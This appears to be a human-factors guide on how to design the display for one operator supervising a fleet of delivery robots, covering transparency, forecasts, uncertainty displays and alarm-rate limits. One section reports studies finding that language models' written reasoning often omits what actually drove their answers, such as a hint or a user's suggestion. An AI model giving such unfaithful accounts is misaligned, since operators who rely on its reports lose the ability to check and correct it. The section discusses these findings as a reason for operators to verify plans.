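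In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments, each with between 10 and 176 participants. Two found higher workload with fuller displays, but neither result looks like information overload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display. In the other, people supervising a robot on a track reported more *physical* workload, which the experimenters attributed to reading the extra text.

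The review gives some support to the idea that showing a system's reasoning helps people judge its proposals but gets in the way when they juggle tasks. In six of the experiments, people responded to proposals. None of these found a change in workload, and most of those that measured accuracy found an improvement. In five, people supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, with moderately good results. In the other six, they only watched, and the benefits were unclear.

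But having several tasks does not seem to cancel the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson's operators benefited from transparency in two experiments while running a plant. In an earlier Western Australian experiment, people used advice more accurately with the fuller display even while doing a second task without automated help, though the distraction still hurt their performance. If the averages are correct, the aviators also multitasked better with the panel.

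A more obvious worry is that 12 of the 17 experiments in the review did not use experts. Students have less to lose from a wrong answer and no habits for monitoring a plant or fleet. However, licensed nuclear operators took part in all three of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, and only the third turned out badly. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite studies of experts in ship navigation and other fields, and the results generally favour transparency. Expertise alone can't explain the difference, though experts may need different information because they often watch a running system instead of answering one piece of advice after another.

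Separate panels look like a better explanation. The nuclear displays worked well when they put information beside the component it described, and badly when operators had to look elsewhere to follow a program. But the third experiment also changed the automation from controlling components to running the whole plant, so the panels may not be the cause. The first two experiments also had some separate displays, and the students' bar graphs helped even though they were an added panel.

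A more useful distinction may be whether the added information saves the operator some work. The students had to combine scores, weights and weather to choose a vehicle, and the graphs did part of this calculation for them. The nuclear operators had to know the state of the plant, but the extra displays in the third experiment showed the state of a program. If this explanation is right, a delivery operator would benefit from seeing that robot 7 proposes to use the road because the van leaves only 40 centimetres of pavement, but a running log of the robot's planning software would only add to the operator's reading. The explanation fits most of the results, but none of these experiments was designed to test it.

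### Trading understanding against workload

Some researchers have tried to put the trade-off between understanding and workload into a formula. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen quantity. An explanation in their scheme is a simplified picture that sorts many details into a few groups. The method looks for the picture that makes this quantity as large as possible:

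I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is the full set of details, such as every stretch of pavement on the map. Y is what the person needs to predict, such as how much the robot wants to use or avoid each stretch. Z is the simplified picture shown to the person. I(Y; Z) measures how much information Z gives about Y, and I(X; Z) measures how much detail Z carries about X. Both are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The number β sets how heavily detail is penalized. The best explanation gives the most information about Y after subtracting β for each bit of detail about X.

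Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach any of 16 stretches of pavement, and it avoids eight of them. A map that gives each stretch its own colour carries 4 bits of detail, 1 of which concerns whether the robot avoids the stretch. If β is 0.2, this map scores 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. A map with one colour for "avoids" and another for "uses" carries only that 1 relevant bit, so it scores 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A two-colour map that divides the town into north and south, with four avoided stretches in each half, also carries 1 bit, but that bit is unrelated to what the robot avoids, so the map scores −0.2. A simpler map therefore helps only if its groups match what the operator needs to know. If β is above 1, even the map of avoided and used stretches scores below zero, and the best choice is to show no map.

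Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. In one experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of five-by-five grids in which every square had a value for a software agent, and the researchers analysed the answers of 45. Each map had one to eight coloured regions. Some maps grouped squares by value and others by an irrelevant feature, such as column, so the researchers could vary a map's detail separately from its usefulness. Participants then ranked features of the agent's goals by importance, drew the best path across the grid and rated their workload.

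People understood less when a map predicted the values less accurately. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation between detail and workload was weaker, at 0.53 in a grid with randomly placed values and 0.23 in a grid whose values changed smoothly. The second was too weak to distinguish from chance. When the researchers combined the two grids and allowed for differences between people, more detail was associated with more workload.

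The formula is a good guide to what to leave out, but it can't be used to set β for a tired operator with three robots waiting. It also penalizes every detail in an explanation and ignores the mental work that the explanation saves. The students' bar graphs added detail to the screen, yet the students rated their workload lower. The grid experiment measured whether people understood an agent's goals, not whether they could catch its mistakes. An operator may understand why robot 7 is heading for the underpass and still not notice that its flood data is out of date.

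### Letting the operator ask for detail

If the right amount of detail varies so much, the operator could choose it case by case. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the vehicle-choosing task and an adviser that was right 80% of the time. They compared a plain display, a full display, and a full display available on request. They hoped people who asked for the reasoning would read it more carefully and so catch more errors.

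In the first experiment, 73 students asked for the full display on 39% of missions, and twelve of them never asked for it. Students asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but the money at stake made no reliable difference. The students rated their workload higher when they could choose the display than when it was fixed, even though the part with the choice had half as many missions.

The second experiment used a simpler arrangement in which 88 students could open the full display with one click at any point in a mission. They opened it on 43% of missions, but 21 students never did and 12 always did. Opening it took no extra time and added no clutter, so busy operators might open it even less often. Having the choice did not improve people's use of the advice compared with a fixed display in either experiment.

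These experiments are weak evidence against detail on demand, because the permanent full display did not improve accuracy either. An earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe was more encouraging. It compared people who could ask for information when they needed it with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could ask did so on 68% of trials, and they decided faster and trusted the system more, with similar accuracy. Detail on demand thus looks better than forcing people through every step, but it does not reliably get them to check.

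### A rule for constant, phase-specific and on-demand detail

These results suggest choosing which reasoning to show based on when it could change the operator's decision. A "phase" here is a recognisable stretch of the work, such as reviewing a proposal or helping a stuck robot.

- **Show it constantly** if the operator could need it at any glance and can take it in without leaving the map. It should fit in a symbol or a few words beside the robot.
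- **Show it for a phase** if it matters to a decision that the system can see coming. The display should put it beside that decision and remove it afterwards.
- **Show it on demand** if the operator can decide safely without it. Anything that could reveal a serious error in the system's proposal must not depend on the operator's asking.

For the delivery fleet, the part that is always displayed might be "waiting: van" beside robot 7 on the map. The full route calculation doesn't belong there, because the operator has nothing to decide about most robots most of the time, and 20 sets of reasons would distract from the one that matters.

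When robot 7 asks to go round the van on the road, its reasons become useful to the operator. The request should include the width of the remaining pavement, the traffic the robot has detected and how long it expects to be on the road. It should also list any known closure or hazard that the plan leaves out. The display should keep these facts even when the operator is busy, because the time-pressure experiment gives no reason to think that hiding them would help. It can remove them once the operator has decided.

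The robot's rejected routes, their scores and older camera images can stay hidden until the operator clicks to see them. They help explain why a robot keeps choosing a bad street, but the operator can usually approve or refuse a single crossing without them. The earlier table's choice to show the reasons for a route only on request therefore suits a robot that is travelling normally, but not one that is asking for approval or whose route conflicts with information at the control station.

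How often operators open a panel helps designers decide where to put it, but is not enough on its own. If operators open it for almost every proposal, its contents should probably move into the proposal itself. If they rarely open it, the designer should first check whether it would have prevented any bad decisions, since more than a fifth of the students in the second on-demand experiment never opened the full display.

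## Show plans and projections

To decide whether to intervene, an operator who knows why robot 7 is waiting also needs to know what will happen if nobody acts. People get worse at predicting this as a fleet grows. *FleetScape* (2026) tested drone pilots with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones on a mixed-reality tabletop display, using SAGAT's freeze-and-ask method. On questions about what would happen to the drones next, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.75 and then to 0.61. Scores for perceiving the drones' present state fell from 0.88 to 0.59 between 5 and 10 drones, but were no worse with 15 (0.63). Forecasting kept getting harder after perception had levelled off, which is a reason to have the system do more of the forecasting for an operator with 20 robots.

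### What a useful forecast contains

A projection is the system's forecast of its next actions and their results, including how uncertain that forecast is. A delivery robot's projection might read: "Turning into Church Street in 40 seconds. Expect to reach the customer at 12:41, give or take 3 minutes. Can be rerouted for the next 30 seconds. Will turn back if the pavement is closed."

An operator who knows the robot's next action can compare the plan with information the robot lacks, such as a flood in the underpass. The expected result lets the operator judge whether the action still serves the delivery. If the operator also knows what would make the robot turn back, they won't mistake its return up Church Street for a fault.

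Designers can easily miscalculate the time left to intervene, which runs out at the last place where the robot can still do something else before the hazard. Suppose the underpass is 150 metres ahead and the last dropped kerb before it is 50 metres ahead. At 6 kilometres an hour, the robot reaches the underpass in 90 seconds, but the operator has only 30 seconds to send it another way. If reading the message, choosing a command and transmitting it take 20 seconds, the warning has to appear at least 33 metres before the kerb. A robot that can safely stop and wait gives the operator more time, and its forecast should include how long it can wait.

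### Ways to display a forecast

A planned route is probably easiest to read as a line on the map, because the operator is already looking there. *SafeSpect* (2025), which presents an augmented-reality display for drone inspections, cites earlier work in which drawing a drone's next movements or flight path into the scene made operation more efficient and accurate. But 20 full routes across a town centre would be hard to tell apart. The map could show the next two minutes of travel for every robot, about 200 metres, and the whole route only for the robot that the operator has selected. Marks at one-minute intervals along the line would show when the robot will reach each point.

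A timeline gives each robot a row and marks the moments when it will reach a customer, run low on charge or need a decision. It makes clear that two robots will both need help at 12:40, which is hard to see on a map. But the operator also has to look in a second place and match the rows to the dots on the map. The separate displays in the nuclear start-up experiment may have failed for a similar reason.

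A short sentence can state a condition or exception that is awkward to draw, but people read sentences one at a time. At four words a second, a 15-word forecast takes nearly 4 seconds to read, and reading one for each of 20 robots takes 75 seconds. So sentences work well for a robot that needs a decision from the operator, but poorly for keeping up with the rest.

A what-if comparison shows two plans side by side on the same measures. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical car that plans to take the highway to the airport while its driver prefers city streets. Before they set off, the car projects both routes onto the road with their times and costs, and the driver picks one. This display takes the most effort to read, since the operator has to take in two plans and the difference between them. It is worth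 showing only when there is a real choice, and it can leave out whatever is the same in both plans.

A predictive display compensates for delay when an operator drives a robot by hand over a radio link. The picture is slightly old when it arrives, and the robot moves further before the operator's command reaches it. If the video takes 0.4 seconds and the command 0.2 seconds, a robot at walking pace is about a metre beyond where the picture shows it by the time it responds. The display calculates that position from the robot's speed and steering and draws a ghost outline there for the operator to steer by. This gives the operator a second robot to watch on the screen. The display also predicts only the robot's movement, so it doesn't show a child who stepped off the kerb after the last video frame. The outline helps when an operator has to rescue a robot from a kerb, but adds little when the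 operator is supervising robots that steer themselves.

### One plan at three levels

A system's messages to its operator can vary in transparency level, task abstraction and medium. The transparency level, which builds on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, is whether a message gives the system's current state, its reasoning or its projections. Task abstraction ranges from immediate actions (operational) through short sequences of actions (tactical) to the overall goal (strategic). The medium could be sight, sound or touch, for example. The route comparison in Li and colleagues' car display is a visual projection at the strategic level.

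For the delivery fleet, it is easier to call the levels of abstraction movement, task and mission. The same robot could describe one plan in nine ways before the designer has even chosen a medium:

| Level | Current action or plan | Reason | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Stopped at the kerb | A cyclist is passing | Will start crossing in 4 seconds |
| Task | Going round by Church Street | A van leaves too little pavement | Reaches the customer at 12:41, 5 minutes late |
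| Mission | Delivering the meal before the parcel | The meal has the earlier deadline | Both delivered and home by 13:20 |

The task row contains most of what the operator of 20 robots can usefully change. An operator supervising a whole fleet cannot read and respond to a forecast that expires in 4 seconds, so movement-level projections are better shown to the cyclist, with a light on the robot, or to an operator who is already helping that robot. Mission-level projections matter when the operator is moving work from one robot to another.

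Li and colleagues advise against mixing levels in a single message. This keeps messages short but can hide the connection the operator most needs. For example, a blocked kerb is a small problem unless waiting there will make the next three deliveries late. Showing the kerb and the deliveries on two adjacent lines would follow the advice and still show the connection.

Their advice on timing needs more caution. They recommend showing the current state in real time and holding projections until the operator has a lull. This works for the 13:20 return, but if the operator has only 30 seconds to act on a projection, it can't wait. The design space helps designers notice options, but its three worked scenarios are illustrations rather than experiments, so it gives no evidence that one combination works better than another.

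### Experiments that added projections

Few experiments have tested projections separately from the other information on a display. The study of the simulated robotic mule comes closest. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the mule through four versions of its display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants predicted the mule's future state better when a display that already gave its reasons also showed its predicted resource use and arrival time. They also better understood the reasons for its actions, perhaps because knowing where it was going helped explain its route. The effect on understanding was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

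Adding uncertainty to the mule's display brought no further benefit. Bhaskara gives a less favourable account, based on a 2016 report from the same project, in which predictions improved situation awareness but predictions with uncertainty did not. In related work, Chen, Barnes and colleagues also found that adding uncertainty didn't raise trust further (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, 2017).

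Showing uncertainty worked better when people had to choose between plans. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated Mercado's base-defence task but added projections and uncertainty separately, where Mercado had added them together. The first display gave the plan and the reasoning, the second added projections, and the third added uncertainty. People performed best with the third display, and their workload was no higher. They took longer to respond as the display grew fuller, which had not happened in Mercado's experiment. Some of the delay may come from looking back and forth, because Stowers and colleagues moved most of the extra information from the map, where Mercado had put it, to a separate area below.

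People don't necessarily like the display that helps them most. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn that showing uncertainty may harm usability and trust. Bhaskara notes that usability ratings fell when Stowers's team added uncertainty to their display, but rose in Mercado's experiment. A designer who chooses a display by user ratings might remove the part that improves users' decisions.

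Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two drone studies where showing the flight path improved situation awareness. Their reference list points to two papers by Ting Chen and colleagues, *The effect of autonomy transparency in human-robot interactions* from 2014 and a follow-up from 2015. Participants supervised several drones of different kinds, steered them away from hazards and marked items of interest in a search area. In the 2014 experiment, people who could see more of what each drone could do by itself had reliably better situation awareness and lower workload. Ting Chen's doctoral thesis on this work, *Management of multiple heterogeneous unmanned aerial vehicles through capability transparency* (2016), reports similar benefits across numerous trials in Australia and France.

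These results are good evidence for showing people what a drone can do, but weaker evidence for showing projections. According to the review, the display presented the drone's previous, present or projected path, so the benefit might have come from seeing where the drone had been. Some of the information also came as messages, such as a drone's request that the operator control its altitude and speed while it followed its path. Such a request clarifies who does what, which might have helped without any forecast.

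The review's clearest negative result comes from an experiment, almost certainly the one Guznov, Lyons and colleagues published in 2020, in which people supervised a ground robot as it found its way along a track. In one condition, the robot sent text messages reporting what it had detected and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. In another, the messages also gave the expected outcome, that turning would avoid a collision. Adding the expected outcome did not improve situation awareness.

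This is weak evidence against projections, because anyone who knows that a robot is turning away from an obstacle can guess that it is trying not to hit it. The mule's human teammates, by contrast, would have struggled to predict its arrival time themselves. A delivery robot should likewise forecast things its operator couldn't easily work out, such as "the detour will leave 7% charge", rather than report "turning to avoid the van".

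### Showing uncertainty

A forecast of 7% charge doesn't show how far off it might be. In the vehicle-choosing experiment, labels showing the adviser's confidence made no overall difference, so it matters how the system shows uncertainty and whether the operator can act on it.

Words such as "likely" are quick to read but mean different things to different people. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to interpret phrases from climate reports. People took "very likely", officially a chance above 90%, to mean closer to even odds. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the words. Reading "very likely (over 90%)" takes the operator almost no extra effort.

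Ranges are more precise, but people can misread them. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found in *The advantages of predictive interval forecasts for non-expert users* that some people mistook the ends of a drawn temperature range for the day's high and low. Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* that the widening cone around a storm's predicted path led people to think the storm itself would grow. An operator might in the same way read a widening band around a robot's path as the space the robot will take up. Drawing several possible paths as thin lines, or showing a time range beside the destination, would avoid this.

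A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a fixed number of dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. If 4 of 50 dots fall in the "flat battery" area, the chance of a flat battery is about 8%, and the operator can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. The plots also did better than uncertainty in words and numbers, whose results depended on which probability the text gave. However, participants made one decision at a time, and showing a 50-dot plot for each of 20 robots would put 1,000 dots on the screen.

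The battery forecast shows how much the form can matter. Suppose robots 5 and 12 are heading home, and the best estimate is that each will arrive with 7% of its charge. Robot 5 is on a flat street the fleet uses every day. Robot 12 has a steep route it has rarely driven, so its forecast is less certain.

| Form of the forecast | Robot 5 | Robot 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 7% left | 7% left |
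| Range (80% of outcomes) | 3–11% left | 1–13% left |
| Chance of finishing the route | 99% | 92% |

The figures assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for robot 5 and 5 for robot 12. As in the earlier example, fetching a flat robot takes 60 minutes of staff time and a detour to a charger takes 4. Robot 5 has a 1% chance of running flat, so leaving it alone would take an average of 0.6 minutes of staff time, and it should carry on. Robot 12 has an 8% chance, which raises the average to 4.8 minutes, so it should take the detour. The break-even point is a 6.7% chance of running flat.

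The single number doesn't distinguish the two robots. The range shows that robot 12's outcome is less certain, but it may still mislead, because both ends are above zero, which suggests the robot will get home either way. An 80% range leaves out the worst 10% of outcomes, which are the ones that matter here. The chance of finishing is the best thing to show for this decision, although the range would be more useful for deciding whether a robot has enough charge for another delivery. On the map, the operator could see "92% chance of getting home; charger detour 4 min; decide by 12:36", with the dot plot one click away.

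This works only if the percentages are right. Out of 100 trips with a forecast of 92%, about 92 should end at the depot. If the forecasting software has no data from icy hills, a 92% forecast on one is a guess, and the display should show that the robot is outside the conditions covered by the software's data.

### How forecasts mislead

An operator who reads "arrives 12:41" may pass it on to the customer as a promise. Taking "waiting at the kerb" as a promise is more dangerous, because the operator may look away just before the robot crosses. Different wording for forecasts and commitments can help. The display would use "expects to" for anything that depends on traffic, weather or other people, and "will not cross without your approval" only if the software enforces it.

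A forecast can also stay on the screen after the robot has changed its plan. An outdated path on the map looks like a current one, so it may be worse than no path. One remedy is to number each plan and attach that number to every forecast made from it. When a new plan arrives, the console can then remove the old path, arrival time and battery estimate together, even if their replacements take a few seconds. Li and colleagues' advice to defer projections until a lull creates a similar risk, because a projection may be out of date by the time the operator sees it. The console should recalculate a deferred projection before showing it.

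The operator needs to see the current plan and perhaps one alternative, the one most likely to require a decision. The rest can stay hidden unless conditions change. Showing every possible future is no safer, and it gives the operator too much to follow. If each robot faces three junctions with two choices at each, it has eight possible routes, and 20 robots have 160.

### When the stated reason is not the real cause

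Operators often judge a forecast by the reason given for it. A conventional route planner adds up scores for distance, slope and traffic, so its software can report which factor decided the route. But a language model that plans in words explains its choice by generating more text, which may leave out what drove the choice. The same problem arises if a conventional planner picks the route and a language model writes the message about it.

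A model's chain of thought is the text it writes as it works towards an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. Among other things, the steps in the text must affect the answer, and the text must state every critical cause of the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models this way, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet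 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Because the rates vary so much between models, and new models appear every few months, a designer has to test the model that the fleet will use.

Young found that when the hint was an answer the user had suggested, the reasoning mentioned it only 53.9% of the time. If an operator remarks that the bridge is probably closed, a software agent might avoid the bridge for that reason but cite the traffic. The operator would then see what looks like independent support for their guess.

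Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the working, whatever it contains. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer misses this information. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

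*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, if the operator's remark prompted a robot to measure the pavement, and the robot then turned back because the pavement was too narrow, "too narrow" would be a real reason, though an incomplete one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether what follows changes. It finds that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning influences the answer, so a good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee one on another.

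The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, in response to ordinary questions, models justified biased answers without mentioning the bias and took illogical shortcuts. It concludes that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. An operator can therefore refuse a plan because its stated reason is out of date, but still needs to check anything that could cause serious harm, even when the stated reason sounds sensible.

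A stronger test of a reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", though they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model misread the code in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names had caused the error.

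Reliable explanations were hard to get without running such an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none made it better at predicting which changes would alter the model's behaviour. They also trained models to explain themselves. On new cases, those explanations helped weaker AI readers predict the model's behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

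The control station can run the same kind of experiment on a delivery robot's plan. If a robot reports a detour because of roadworks, the station can rerun the planner with the roadworks removed. If the detour disappears, that supports the robot's explanation. If it remains, the roadworks may be irrelevant, or another obstacle, such as a street market, may be enough to cause the detour by itself, so the station should also try removing both. This takes one or two extra calculations with a conventional planner. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so it needs repeated runs. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 per version in their evaluations, and a full investigation cost about $1–2. That is affordable for a decision the fleet makes every day, but the runs take too long for an operator who has 30 seconds to reroute a robot.

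## Work out how many messages an operator can handle

An operator who has 30 seconds to reroute a robot can use them all only if no other robot needs help at the same time. How often requests overlap depends on the number of robots, how often each one needs help and how long the operator takes to respond. A designer can estimate this with simple arithmetic before building the interface, but an estimate based on normal conditions will be badly wrong when one event stops the whole fleet.

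### Alarm limits from process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have had published limits on message rates since 1999, when EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, issued a guide to alarm systems called Publication 191. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce its ratings for the number of alarms one operator receives in ten minutes:

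| Alarms in 10 minutes | Normal running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
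| More than 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

The guide gave no rating for 2–5 alarms in normal running or for 10–20 after an upset, and Reising and Montgomery's study team supplied those two ratings. The figures come from the 1999 edition. Anyone writing a limit into a contract should check it against the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, has similar targets. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives them as about one alarm per operator every ten minutes and less than 1% of the time in an "alarm flood". A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

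These limits apply only to messages that need an answer. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". In the delivery fleet, a robot's request for help would count as an alarm, but its moving dot on the map would not.

The limit for normal running is based on the time an operator needs to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond, which the IChemE Safety Centre puts at about ten minutes on average. The limit after an upset has some experimental support. Reising and two colleagues watched video recordings of operators handling upsets in a realistic training simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on mental workload suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8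 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

This is still fairly thin evidence for a rule that whole industries follow. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, but adds that the published targets need more human-factors research to validate them. Reising and Montgomery also report a complaint from plant companies that the EEMUA limits ignore context, such as the plant's size and how much of it is automated.

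Plants meet the limit for normal running more often than the limit for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected 90 months' worth of data from 37 operator consoles. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and roughly another quarter averaged between one and two. But every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 of the 37 had at least one with more than 100. Consoles in general probably did worse, because companies found it easier to supply data from their better ones.

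The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed an alarm flood. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and staff kept one of them running when they should have shut it down. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel behind it and flowed through the pressure relief system into a flare line, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

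HSE's later leaflet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator had one every 4.8 seconds. At 49 seconds an alarm, each could have dealt with about 13. HSE lists the number of alarms as a failure alongside poor maintenance, an unassessed plant modification, and screens that gave no overview of the process. So fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators a better chance of finding the blocked vessel.

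A fleet designer can more safely reuse the method behind these limits than the numbers themselves. If each of the 20 delivery robots runs for 10 minutes between requests and needs half a minute of help, the operator gets about 19 requests in ten minutes, nearly twice the threshold for an alarm flood. But half a minute is less than 49 seconds, and a robot responds to advice much sooner than a refinery does. At half a minute each, 16 requests would fill 80% of ten minutes.

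### How many robots one operator can serve

Fan-out is the number of autonomous systems one operator can serve. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers developed the measure in the early 2000s, and a later version includes waiting:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

NT (neglect time) is how long a robot runs unaided, IT (interaction time) is how long the operator takes to help it, and WT (wait time) is how long it waits for that help to begin. With an NT of 10 minutes, an IT of half a minute and no waiting, fan-out is 10/0.5 + 1 = 21. While one robot runs unaided for 10 minutes, the operator can help 20 others for half a minute each.

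If each robot waits two minutes for help, fan-out falls to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5. That seems too low, because the operator can help another robot while one waits. The result makes more sense as the fleet size at which, on average, one robot is stopped. Each robot is stopped for 2.5 minutes in every 12.5, or a fifth of the time, so a fleet of five has an average of one stopped. Whether that is the right limit depends on how much harm a stopped robot causes, since blocking a wheelchair ramp is worse than letting a meal go cold.

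A robot may wait because it is in a queue, because the operator needs time to work out what is happening around it, or because the operator has not noticed its request. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated these delays for a fleet of drones. Including them cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from lost situation awareness. A faster interface for giving advice would do little to shorten the wait when the operator has not noticed the request.

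Utilisation, the share of the operator's time taken up by messages and requests, is another check on the same fleet. If no robot ever has to wait, each one needs half a minute of help in every 10.5 minutes, so twenty robots take up 20 × 0.5 / 10.5, or about 95% of the operator's time. That leaves the operator less than three minutes an hour to look at the map, take a phone call or notice that a robot has gone quiet, even though the fleet is within the fan-out of 21. Fourteen robots take up about 67% of the operator's time.

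The best-known limit is 70% utilisation, which Cummings and Guerlain (2007) proposed in *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* as the point where situation awareness and performance begin to decline. In their experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Situation awareness and three measures of performance were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it can't locate the point of decline precisely, and the limit may differ for delivery robots. The 80% ceiling in the alarm research suggests the right figure could be somewhat higher.

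For this fleet, an error in the help time matters more than the choice of limit. Raising the limit from 70% to 80% increases the number of robots allowed from 14 to 16. But if helping a robot takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the 70% limit allows only 10. Designers should therefore time real requests from the moment the operator turns to the robot until the operator is free again, including the seconds spent working out where the robot is and what it needs.

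Even with 14 robots, some will sometimes have to wait for help, because requests don't arrive evenly spaced. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which one repairer looks after many machines. The model assumes that running times and help times are exponentially distributed with the same averages as before (10 minutes and half a minute), and that the operator helps robots in the order they ask.

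| Robots | Utilisation with no waiting | Utilisation with random requests | Average wait | Robots standing still, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 46% | 19 seconds | 0.8 |
| 14 | 67% | 63% | 36 seconds | 1.4 |
| 20 | 95% | 84% | 83 seconds | 3.2 |

Going from 14 robots to 20 increases the fleet by 43% but more than doubles the wait. Utilisation is lower than in the simple calculation because a robot waiting in the queue makes no new requests. An operator's log might therefore show 84% utilisation, which looks tolerable, while three robots stand waiting in the street. The designer needs to record waiting times as well as utilisation.

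### What the published delivery-robot figures measure

A delivery robot service in Seoul now has about the same staffing as the running example. Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots, announced on 2 December 2026 that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. It also said that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. The Korea Times reported the announcement in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), which is the source for the figures in Rojas (2026), *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*.

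The company also changed what operators do, so the fall in interventions doesn't explain the whole increase by itself, even though two or three robots times eight is 16 to 24. According to Segye Ilbo's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다*, an operator at first had to watch two or three robots continuously, but the system now forwards only the situations that need action. Continuous watching would have limited the operator to a few robots no matter how rarely they needed help.

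The 99.2% in the headlines is a share of distance. It can't be used to calculate NT or IT, because a robot covers no distance during, say, a five-minute wait for advice. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves about 56 kilometres with human involvement, but the company doesn't say how many requests there were or how long each one took.

The distance also suggests that few of the robots move at once. The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month. If a robot averages 5 kilometres an hour on a trip, 7,000 kilometres takes 1,400 robot-hours, so only three or four robots are moving at a typical moment, though more will be at mealtimes. The Seoul figures are therefore good evidence that one person can be responsible for 20 robots that often stand idle, but weaker evidence that one person can serve 20 moving robots.

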